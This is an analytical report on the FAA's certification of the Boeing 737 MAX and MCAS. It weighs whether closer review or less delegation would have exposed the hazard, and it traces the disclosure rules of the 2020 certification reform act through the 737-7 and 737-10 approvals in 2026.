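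## Would closer FAA review have caught the danger?

FAA engineers would probably have objected to MCAS if they had known how far it could move the stabilizer, but keeping more of the review inside the agency would not by itself have given them that information. The FAA kept approval of both MCAS safety analyses until the last winter of the project, and its engineers still had the wrong limit for that movement. In other disputes with Boeing, they understood the hazard, and their managers overruled them.

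### The case against delegation

Critics of delegation argue that the FAA did not know how strong MCAS was because it had handed the review to Boeing. They say FAA engineers would have made Boeing change the design if they had known, so with less delegation the MAX would have entered service without the flaw. This argument also assumes that FAA managers would have backed an engineer who objected.

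The best support for the view that closer review would have caught the danger comes from the Joint Authorities Technical Review. The panel believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS "would likely have resulted in design changes" that made the aircraft safer, and that an issue paper would probably have exposed the stabilizer's power to overcome the elevators. But it did not object to heavy delegation in itself, as long as the regulator stayed engaged and supervised the work.

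The two opinions are compatible because involvement and delegation are separate. The FAA can let a Boeing unit member sign for a document and still study the design closely. It can also keep the signature for itself and hardly look at the design, which is close to what happened with MCAS.

### Did delegation keep the facts from the FAA?

The timeline weakens the critics' case against delegation. Boeing strengthened MCAS in March 2016, and the FAA kept the right to approve the two main safety analyses for about nine months after that. The revised stabilizer analysis that Boeing sent in November still described the weaker version. If the FAA had never delegated either document, its engineers would have reviewed the same outdated description.

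Lack of knowledge about MCAS also contributed to the delegation. The engineer who recommended delegating the system safety assessment did not know that MCAS had changed, and managers delegated such documents because they thought the risks were low. An accurate analysis might have led the FAA to keep responsibility for the assessment.

The Special Committee of the Department of Transportation counts it in the FAA's favour that the agency delegated the flight control system only "after several years of design review and discussion". This is hard to reconcile with what FAA engineers told the Inspector General, that they first examined MCAS in detail after the Lion Air crash. The committee had reason to be less critical, since it made no technical evaluation of the aircraft and in January 2020 still described MCAS as an extension of speed trim, a system with 200 million flight hours.

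The flight tests are better evidence for the critics. The FAA initially kept 67 of the 129 certification flight-test plans for itself, and the staff who took part learned through the flights that Boeing had redesigned MCAS. That knowledge stayed in their office and did not reach colleagues who worked from Boeing's documents. The House Transportation Committee blames this partly on the lack of any central FAA authority over the whole certification.

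### With the right figure

According to the Special Committee, the certification analysis rated an MCAS failure as less hazardous than a runaway stabilizer, an emergency pilots already train for. An engineer who knew how far MCAS could really move the stabilizer could have checked that comparison on paper.

A runaway at the 737's normal flaps-up trim rate moves the stabilizer 0.2 degrees a second. MCAS moved it at 0.27 degrees a second but stopped at its limit. In the worst case, the pilot taps the thumb switch after each movement, and MCAS waits five seconds and starts again. The average rates are then:

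0.6 degrees ÷ (2.2 + 5) seconds = 0.08 degrees a second, for the version in Boeing's filings

2.5 degrees ÷ (9.3 + 5) seconds = 0.17 degrees a second, for the version Boeing built

After 23 seconds, an ordinary runaway would have moved the stabilizer 4.6 degrees, the version of MCAS in the filings about 2.2 degrees, and the version on the aircraft about 4.9 degrees. The rating was therefore reasonable for the filed version but wrong for the one on the aircraft. Pulling back on the column would also have stopped an ordinary runaway, but not MCAS.

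An engineer who saw this might have concluded that a false activation could be catastrophic. FAA guidance would then have ruled out relying on a single vane, and Boeing would have had to change the design regardless of how it expected pilots to react.

A serious objection to this reasoning is that Boeing's own engineers had the figures. They knew the limit and the reset, and some knew that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to react, but they still expected crews to trim the aircraft back each time. The FAA held much the same view of pilots. Its inspectors agreed with Boeing that a malfunctioning MCAS would look like runaway trim, for which there was a checklist, and the four-second reaction time came from the agency's own guidance.

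To catch the danger, someone would have had to question that assumption. That was the job of human-factors specialists, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA had very few of them in its nationwide certification organisation. Nobody flagged MCAS as needing their attention.

The FAA's conduct after the Lion Air crash supports both sides. Once it had the facts, the agency decided within nine days of the accident that Boeing must change the design, but it trusted pilots to manage until the new software was ready. It made that decision after 189 people had died, and an engineer raising the same concern in 2016 would have had only a calculation as evidence.

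An issue paper did not guarantee a good result either. In an issue paper on pilot training, the FAA raised the concern that the MAX's many small differences from the NG might together require more than Level B training. Boeing replied that no earlier project had set such a precedent and that FAA guidance did not require anyone to consider the combined effect. The FAA accepted Boeing's answer on 26 January 2016.

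Another issue paper covered development assurance, which means checking that the requirements for a complex system are complete and correct before and during its construction. Boeing had chosen to follow an industry standard, and the FAA agreed to its method. The international panel later found many instances where Boeing's process fell short of the standard. Boeing had applied the standard only to the changed areas of the aircraft.

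The panel's "likely" therefore seems fair for an issue paper on MCAS, provided nobody reads it as "almost certainly". Such a paper would have brought the right question to the right people, but they could still have accepted a wrong answer.

### When the specialists did know

In the dispute over the MAX's rudder cables, the FAA kept the decision and its specialists saw the hazard. The danger that a bursting engine could disable an aircraft's controls had been known for decades. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke up in flight and cut the hydraulic lines to the rudder and other control surfaces. The crew crash-landed at Sioux City, Iowa, and 112 people died.

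In 1997, when the FAA was assessing the cables on the 737 NG, it thought the controls near the engines should have more redundancy but did not insist on it. It told Boeing that it would review this position if there were new engines or more thrust. The MAX had new engines, yet FAA managers accepted its cables over the objections of the expert panel.

The 18 officials who were overruled were 13 technical specialists, four managers and a pilot. G. Michael Collins, a former FAA engineer who sat on the board overseeing the safety review, described the outcome to the House Transportation Committee. The responsible manager replied that the certification had followed all the rules, orders and procedures, which did not address the panel's objection to the level of safety. Boeing's unit members did not make this decision, so less delegation would not have changed it.

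In the dispute over the 787's lightning protection, managers also overruled the BASOO's specialists on the copper foil. One employee objected that the FAA was allowing Boeing to "further erode the level of safety" without being able to assess the remaining risk. Ali Bahrami, the head of aviation safety, said he had not heard of the dispute until the House committee raised it in November 2019, eight months after the specialists were overruled.

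An older case, also on the 787, better supports the critics of delegation. Collins testified that when the FAA was certifying the aircraft's lithium batteries, one of its engineers proposed enclosing them in a steel container in case of fire. FAA managers did not support the proposal and left the decision to Boeing's unit, which found that the batteries met the FAA's special conditions without a container. In January 2013 batteries burned or smoked on two 787s, and the FAA grounded the fleet and then required a steel container vented to the outside. In this case the FAA already knew of the risk, and its managers used delegation to settle the argument in Boeing's favour.

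The House committee's staff chose these cases to illustrate bias towards Boeing, and they acknowledge that formal dissents of this kind are relatively rare. Three cases cannot show how often managers overruled their engineers, but they are enough to show that knowing about a hazard did not guarantee it would be fixed.

An objection to MCAS might have been more successful than the one to the rudder cables. Boeing could have answered it with software that compared readings from two vanes already on the aircraft, which was probably much cheaper than rearranging control cables. But the objection would have come late, because Boeing's hazard information reached the FAA when the agency was about to start its own certification flights. Any new alert or procedure could also have endangered the Level B training that Boeing had promised its customers.

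### A compliant aircraft

Most official reviews found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the certification process. The Special Committee agreed, and found that both had made good-faith efforts to comply. It called delegation an appropriate and effective tool and warned that dismantling it could endanger the safety record of recent decades.

Sam Graves and Garret Graves, the senior Republicans on the House committee and its aviation subcommittee, read the Inspector General's first report the same way. In a joint statement carried by AJOT, a transport news site, they said the process at the time "was followed". They added that the FAA and Boeing now had to re-evaluate the assumptions behind their decisions. The committee's Democratic staff started from the same point but concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system was fundamentally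 flawed.

Both parties may have conceded too much in accepting that the MAX was compliant. The Joint Authorities Technical Review asked the FAA to look again at whether the plane met the rules on stall demonstrations, flight guidance and the flight manual. It could not determine, for example, how Boeing had shown compliance with the current flight guidance rule, since the autopilot did not disconnect when the stick shaker went off. "Compliant" meant that the FAA had accepted Boeing's evidence, which for MCAS described an earlier design. Both parties also reached their conclusions before January 2021, when Boeing admitted deceiving the officials who set pilot training.

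Even a reviewer who applied the FAA's rules strictly would have found no missing test, because, according to the Special Committee, the rules did not require anyone to test MCAS for a mechanical failure combined with a human one. Both accidents involved that combination. Christopher Hart, the panel's chairman, wrote that as aircraft systems interact in less foreseeable ways, regulations cannot cover every scenario, so an aircraft that meets all of them is not necessarily safe.

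The FAA had also been slow to modernise its main rule on system safety. A working group of its rulemaking advisory committee recommended changes in 2001, but the agency had still not adopted them when it certified the MAX. The panel called the guidance that manufacturers could keep using "geriatric". It also noted that some Boeing engineers described their work as meeting individual requirements, without necessarily appreciating the safety reasons behind them.

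Boeing certified the MAX as an amendment to the 737's existing type certificate. In nearly all its interviews, the Special Committee asked whether a new certificate would have brought closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and every expert said no. The people interviewed included FAA staff and Boeing engineers who had worked on the MAX, so the group was not impartial. But their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a new certificate would have reopened review of the parts carried over from the NG, whereas MCAS was new and the FAA already had to review it.

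The MAX was certified as an amended design, so the review excluded parts carried over from earlier 737s, including the angle-of-attack system. The plane had to meet only some paragraphs of the current rule on crew alerts. A new certificate would have required a review of the angle-of-attack vanes and compliance with the whole rule. Reviewing the vanes would probably have done little to expose the flaw, because examining a vane by itself would not have revealed what MCAS did with its reading. Better alerts might have helped the crews once the vane had failed.

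### What foreign authorities had been told

Other countries' regulators also approved the MAX, and they had not delegated anything to Boeing's unit. But they used a process called validation, in which one regulator trusts another's system and avoids repeating the work. Some regulators, especially those with less capacity of their own, accept an FAA approval without asking for anything further.

The European regulator, EASA, and Transport Canada went further and reviewed Boeing's development assurance for the MAX, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review found that nobody had identified the accident scenario during testing and certification. EASA came closest to asking a useful question when it recommended that Boeing submit its study of single and multiple failures, but that study did not cover one false vane reading by itself.

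It is uncertain what Boeing told these foreign authorities. The company says it disclosed MCAS to them by name, while the 2013 e-mail records a plan to describe it to EASA as an addition to speed trim. Boeing could have done both, and neither account shows whether any foreign regulator learned of the 2.5-degree limit. One FAA engineer told Gates that foreign regulators had also believed the 0.6-degree figure, but he was describing agencies other than his own.

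The Special Committee found that some foreign authorities based their own pilot training on the FAA's Flight Standardization Board reports, which the agency writes for US airlines. The MAX report omitted MCAS, so any regulator that copied its training requirements left out MCAS too.

Validation is a weak test of what closer review could have achieved, because it is meant to avoid a second full review. It does suggest that reviewers outside the American delegation system, like those inside it, depended on Boeing to tell them what had changed.

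### Weighing the explanations

None of the inquiries tested the rival explanations against one another. A rough test is to imagine changing only one thing in the history and ask what would probably have followed.

| The one change | Probable result |
|---|---|
| The FAA keeps approval of both MCAS analyses to the end | Very little, since its engineers would still have had a description of the weaker MCAS |
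| Boeing updates the analyses in 2016 | Reviewers see the limit quadruple and probably question it, though they might still trust pilots to react in time |
| FAA flight-test staff tell the engineers about the redesign | The engineers ask Boeing for a current analysis, with much the same result |
| The FAA has more specialists | A better chance that someone works out the effect of repeated steps or doubts the four-second reaction |
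| The rules require simulator tests with a false vane reading | Boeing sees pilots struggle with the warnings and the trim together, whatever the FAA knows |
| Managers always back their specialists | Nothing, because no specialist had objected to MCAS |

On this view, Boeing's failure to update its analyses did more damage than the delegation of their approval. FAA reviewers worked from the outdated analyses, and FAA managers relied on the same information about MCAS when they decided what to delegate. Boeing had also given the system little prominence elsewhere. Its list of twelve significant changes to the aircraft covered MCAS under the eleventh entry, "System revisions".

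The missing simulator test matters about as much. Better disclosure would have given FAA engineers the facts that Boeing's engineers already had, and those facts had not alarmed Boeing. A test with the stick shaker active and the instruments disagreeing could have shown that the shared assumption about pilots was wrong.

FAA managers have been shown to defer to Boeing in other cases, but whether that explains this one has not been tested. The shortage of specialists probably made matters worse, although more engineers reading the same file would have needed some luck to catch the danger.

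Delegation did harm indirectly, because the 2005 system placed barriers between Boeing's unit members and the FAA. In December 2015, one of those members asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could set off MCAS. Under the older system, designated engineers dealt regularly with an FAA contact and might have asked that person too. The BASOO could then have received the question three months before Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

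## What must a manufacturer now tell the FAA?

Since December 2020, federal law has required the FAA to make manufacturers disclose any system that can change an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew, and any later change to that system. Manufacturers must give this information to the FAA, not just to their own employees who do certification work on its behalf. The requirement would have covered the increase in MCAS's limit from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. But as of March 2026 the FAA had not issued the binding rule that puts the requirement into practice, and manufacturers still make the first judgement about whether a change matters.

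### Five kinds of information

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act on 21 December 2020. Section 105 applies to anyone who holds or seeks a type certificate for a transport category airplane, the class that includes airliners. It also covers amended certificates, which are used for derivatives such as the MAX. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a policy notice signed in March 2026, reproduces the section's list of what a manufacturer must disclose. The table compares that list with MCAS as it stood in 2016.

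| What the manufacturer must disclose | Would it have covered MCAS? |
|---|---|
| How a system works and fails, if it can operate a safety-critical control or change the flight path or airspeed without a crew command | Yes |
| How the autopilot and autothrottle work, fail and show their current mode | No, because MCAS operated only with the autopilot off |
| Any failure that the manufacturer expects to be hazardous or catastrophic | Yes in steep manoeuvres, but not in ordinary flight, where Boeing rated a false activation as major |
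| Any handling fault that breaks the rules until software corrects it | Yes |
| The safety assessment of any such automatic system, and of any part whose failure could be hazardous or catastrophic | Yes |

In January 2024 the FAA proposed a rule to carry out the section. The Federal Register's *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024) gives MCAS as an example of software that corrects a handling fault. Under that item, Boeing would have had to say which handling rules the MAX failed without MCAS, rather than describe MCAS only as an addition to speed trim. An FAA engineer reading that disclosure would have seen that MCAS and speed trim did different jobs.

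Part of the duty depends on the manufacturer's own hazard ratings. The Act covers any automatic system that changes the flight path, whatever its rating, but the FAA described the systems it had in mind as ones whose failure "would present a risk rated hazardous or catastrophic". MCAS would have qualified because Boeing rated a false activation as hazardous in a windup turn. A manufacturer that rated false activation of a similar system as major in every flight condition might argue that it had little to disclose.

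### The 2016 redesign under the new duty

Under the proposed rule, a manufacturer would submit its safety-critical information within a year of applying for the certificate, or six months before the date on which it hopes to receive it, whichever comes first. Boeing applied in 2012, so it would have had to describe MCAS in 2013. It would have given the original limit, and it would have been right. (The FAA's proposal puts that limit at 0.55 degrees, which is presumably the exact figure behind the usual 0.6.)

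The duty to report changes would have mattered more. The Act requires a manufacturer to disclose any design change or newly discovered information that would "materially alter" what it has already submitted, and the proposed rule allows three business days. Boeing's programme leaders approved the redesign on Wednesday 30 March 2016. Under that rule, Boeing would have had to give the FAA the 2.5-degree figure by Monday 4 April, seven months before it filed a stabilizer analysis that still described the weaker version.

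In its notice, the FAA asks manufacturers to disclose a change once it is more likely than not to become part of the design. The leaders' approval would clearly have met that test. Manufacturers do not have to report every idea they are considering.

Boeing could still have argued that the change was not material, because it thought high-speed flight was the critical case. The FAA has tried to prevent this argument by defining a material change broadly, as one that could affect the evidence of compliance, an assumption behind the certification, or the agency's decisions about what to delegate. A limit four times as high would meet that definition even if the manufacturer thought it safe. But the manufacturer is the first to decide whether a change meets the definition, and the Boeing engineers who called MCAS a minor matter in June 2016 seem to have believed that it was.

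It is less clear that Boeing would have reported repeated activation under the Act. Its staff saw this on a test flight that month, and the Act covers both failure modes and new information. But they did not think it broke any requirement, and engineers are unlikely to report what they do not regard as a fault. Under the Act, FAA engineers would probably have learned the new limit for a single activation, but they might still have had to work out the cumulative authority from a description of how MCAS reset.

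Counsel Stack's *Type certificates, production certificates, airworthiness certificates, and design and production organization certificates* reprints two other sections, which deal with the start of a project and what happens inside the FAA. Under section 105(c), the FAA had to revise its procedures so that a company seeking an amended certificate lists every new system and intended change in one document at the outset. Boeing's list of significant changes to the MAX had covered MCAS under "System revisions". The new list need include only what the company knows at the time, so it would have included MCAS but not its redesign four years later.

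Section 108 requires the FAA to assemble a team for each application that includes certification staff, experts in flight controls, software and human factors, and representatives of the Flight Standards Service, the branch responsible for pilot training. This is the Act's most direct remedy for what happened with MCAS, when the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the redesign but their colleagues did not. It works only if someone on the team tells the others about the change.

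The Act also requires the FAA to set milestones for assessing whether changes have made a system novel or unusual. An assessment after the MAX's first flights could have prompted the FAA to write an issue paper on MCAS, which it never did.

### Penalties and limits on delegation

The FAA can fine a manufacturer up to $1 million for each knowing violation of the disclosure duty. It must also revoke the airline transport pilot certificate of anyone who knowingly makes a false statement on these matters for a manufacturer. Boeing's technical pilots, who dealt with the FAA on training, could have faced that penalty had it existed then.

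The fine is small next to the $243.6 million Boeing estimated it saved by avoiding simulator training. The penalty also applies only to violations committed "knowingly", and the FAA would have struggled to prove that Boeing's engineers thought the redesign affected the safety analysis.

The Act's limit on delegation might have done more. The FAA may not delegate a finding of compliance or the review of a safety assessment for a critical feature of an airliner until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about human factors. A feature is critical if its failure, alone or combined with other failures, could be hazardous or catastrophic. The Act exempts routine tasks.

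Under this limit, someone at the FAA would have had to examine Boeing's four-second assumption about pilots before the agency delegated the two main MCAS analyses. This provision comes closest to addressing the cause of the crashes. But the assumption came from the FAA's own guidance, and a reviewer who trusted that guidance could have approved the assumption without looking for evidence about real pilots.

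### Who the unit members are, and who may lean on them

Boeing used to choose its unit members with little FAA involvement. Since 1 January 2022, the FAA has had to approve each new member, a decision it cannot delegate to the company. Under the U.S. Code, it has 30 days to accept or reject a candidate. It can withdraw its approval at any time and for any reason, and no court can review the withdrawal. The FAA may let a company use a candidate provisionally while approval is pending, but if it then rejects the person, it must review every decision he or she made in the meantime.

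The FAA also had to check the qualifications of existing members at airliner manufacturers within 18 months. Boeing had roughly 1,500 members, which meant checking more than 80 people a month. Congress authorised $3 million a year for the approval scheme across all companies.

None of this would have done much about MCAS. The unit member who asked in December 2015 whether a single sensor failure could affect the system had asked the right question, and nobody has suggested that he was unqualified. He needed an easy way to put the question to the FAA. Under the Act, neither the company nor the agency may now stop unit members and FAA staff from talking to each other. With that rule in place, he could have called the Boeing oversight office directly, but the rule would not have required him to.

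The Act also makes it illegal for a supervisor at an airliner manufacturer to interfere with a unit member's work for the FAA, and the supervisor personally faces a civil penalty. FindLaw's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* describes two forms of interference. One is "blatant or egregious" behaviour, such as threats or harassment, that a reasonable person would think was meant to influence the member improperly. The other is giving a member duties for the company that conflict with the FAA work.

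The rule on conflicting duties addresses problems that Boeing's unit members described in the 2016 survey, when they cited heavy workloads and confusion between their two roles. The rule on behaviour covers only part of the problem. In the cases the Inspector General documented, managers pressed for a finding without leaving time for a proper review, which a manager can do while remaining polite. Members must also report interference to an office inside their own company, and that office investigates before it reports to the FAA.

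### The missing rule

The FAA issued its first notice on safety-critical information in November 2023, nearly three years after Congress passed the Act. It proposed the rule two months later and extended the notice twice, the second time in March 2026, when it said it was still working on the rule.

The notices are interim policy, which the FAA says does not "have the force and effect of law", and they set out what manufacturers "should" do. Congress directed the FAA to require disclosure, but the FAA has so far only recommended a way of doing it. It is therefore doubtful whether the agency could fine a company for ignoring the notices.

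The FAA says its older regulations already require manufacturers to supply most of this information and keep it current, so the rule would mainly label it as safety-critical. The agency expects the extra cost to be minimal. The older regulations offer limited reassurance, because Boeing was subject to them in 2016 when it left its safety analysis out of date.

The rule would still make certification plans compulsory, although nearly every applicant already submits one, and it would put a deadline on each disclosure. It would also define what a company "knows" about aircraft the FAA has already certified. A certificate holder would have to disclose information known to any unit member, any current manager, or any employee involved in certification. Under that definition, the MAX programme leaders' ignorance of the ten-second simulator result would not have excused Boeing, because several unit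 members knew of it.

For those older designs, a holder need not send the FAA anything it once gave to its own ODA unit, because the FAA does not read the Act's bar on delegation as retroactive. The FAA may therefore never receive some information about aircraft now in service that only members of the manufacturer's unit saw.

The FAA moved faster on a related rule. In August 2024 it revised its main regulation on system safety and standardised how manufacturers assess flight controls, engines and other systems.

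### Recommendations and later reviews

The Department of Transportation's Inspector General made 14 recommendations in February 2021, and the FAA accepted all of them. In mid-2026 the Inspector General's office still listed two as open, and both concern weaknesses that mattered to MCAS.

One recommendation is to update the Changed Product Rule to address new technology in old designs. Because of the present rule, the review of the MAX left out the angle-of-attack sensors. The other recommendation concerns the Aircraft Evaluation Group, which sets pilot training. The Inspector General wants the group to document its approvals formally, record how it runs its test flights, and follow the same procedures in every office. A formal record of why the group agreed to leave MCAS out of the manuals would have made it easier to notice when the reason stopped being true.

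The expert panel that Congress ordered under the Act reported in February 2024 and found a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of its staff on safety culture. Boeing had by then reorganised its ODA unit, which the panel thought had reduced managers' opportunities to interfere. But the panel thought retaliation was still possible, particularly through pay and the rankings that decide who is laid off in a downturn. Neither kind of retaliation is "blatant", and a unit member might never be able to prove it.

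In October 2024 the Inspector General reported that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving problems in Boeing's factories were not effective. Manufacturing had become the more urgent worry after an accident that January.

### What Boeing may sign for itself

On 5 January 2024 a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. The FAA limited Boeing to 38 MAX aircraft a month, according to Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*, and increased its scrutiny of the factories.

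The same article says Boeing lost the power to issue airworthiness certificates after this accident. The FAA says it withdrew that power earlier, for the MAX in 2019, after the crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production defects.

An airworthiness certificate covers a single aircraft, not the design, and is the last step before delivery. News reports that Boeing can "certify its own planes" again can obscure this distinction. An inspector who checked a new MAX against its approved design in 2017 would have passed MCAS, because MCAS was in that design.

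In two steps, Boeing has regained the power to issue airworthiness certificates. According to the FAA (2025), Boeing and the agency issued certificates for some MAX and 787 aircraft in alternate weeks from 29 September 2025, which freed inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. The FAA (2026) found similar production quality in Boeing's weeks and its own over eight months, and from 20 July 2026 it let Boeing issue the certificates for all MAX and 787 aircraft.

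That is reasonable evidence that Boeing's unit members inspect finished aircraft about as well as FAA staff do. But it isn't evidence of how well they judge designs, where the facts are more open to argument and a mistake can affect the whole fleet.

Boeing's authority to approve design work comes from its ODA, which the FAA renewed for three years from 1 June 2025. The delegation system used to certify the MAX therefore remains in place, with tighter rules on who can join the ODA unit and what the FAA can delegate.

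### The 737-7 and the 737-10

The FAA certified the smallest MAX, the 737-7, on 3 August 2026 and the largest, the 737-10, on 20 October. For the 737-7, the FAA (2026) says that it "performed or directly reviewed" significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, human factors and crew alerts. By the end of the original MAX's certification, it had delegated most of the flight control work. The statement does not include the number of plans the FAA kept for the 737-7, so it can't be compared with the original MAX, for which Boeing held 79 of 91 plans in November 2016.

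*FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the 737-10 is the first commercial aircraft to go through the Act's full requirements. Boeing made nearly 1,000 test flights for it. Shortly before approval, the FAA concluded that a software problem with automatic navigation during some missed approaches was not a safety concern.

Both models needed an exemption from Congress. The Act barred the FAA from certifying an airliner without a modern crew-alerting system after December 2022, and neither model has one. Boeing argued that pilots would be safer if every MAX gave the same alerts. Relatives of people killed on the Ethiopian flight opposed this because the crews had faced confusing alerts. Congress granted the exemption that month, but in return required safety changes to the whole MAX fleet.

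The changes include a system to deal with false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. Under the FAA's plan, 737s newly certificated from October 2027 must have them, and existing MAX aircraft must have them by October 2029. The families had a good argument, but the compromise covers MAX aircraft already flying, which enforcing the deadline would not have done. Some of those aircraft may still fly without the changes until more than ten years after the second crash.

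The 737-7's engine anti-ice system is a closer parallel to MCAS. Boeing found that the system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the surrounding structure. In 2023 it asked the FAA for an exemption so that it could deliver the aircraft before it had a fix. Until the fix was ready, pilots would have had to remember to turn the system off within five minutes in dry air. Boeing withdrew the request in January 2024, after the door-plug accident and objections in Congress. Unlike with MCAS, the FAA knew about the hazard, and it then required a redesign before approving the aircraft instead of relying on the crew.

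Industry has complained more about delay than about the disclosure duty. In ABC News' *FAA certifies Boeing's new 737 Max 7 jetliner for flight* (2026), Stephanie Pope, who runs Boeing's airliner division, listed the pandemic and "the transition to new certification processes" among the challenges her engineers had worked through. The Aerospace Industries Association, the manufacturers' trade group, welcomed the 737-7's approval as proof of a system that "remains the benchmark for the world". Boeing first flew the 737-7 in March 2018, so airlines waited more than eight years for a variant of a design already in service. The new rules cannot account for the whole delay, since the grounding, the pandemic and the anti-ice redesign also took time.

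Neither aircraft has been a hard test of the disclosure duty, because after two crashes and several inquiries, everyone at the FAA who worked on a MAX knew what MCAS was, and the agency had every reason to ask about it. In 2016, few people at the FAA were watching the system that Boeing changed, and Boeing's own engineers thought the change was too small to report. A comparable test will come only when a manufacturer makes such a change on another aircraft, and the public may not learn whether the manufacturer told the FAA unless something goes wrong.
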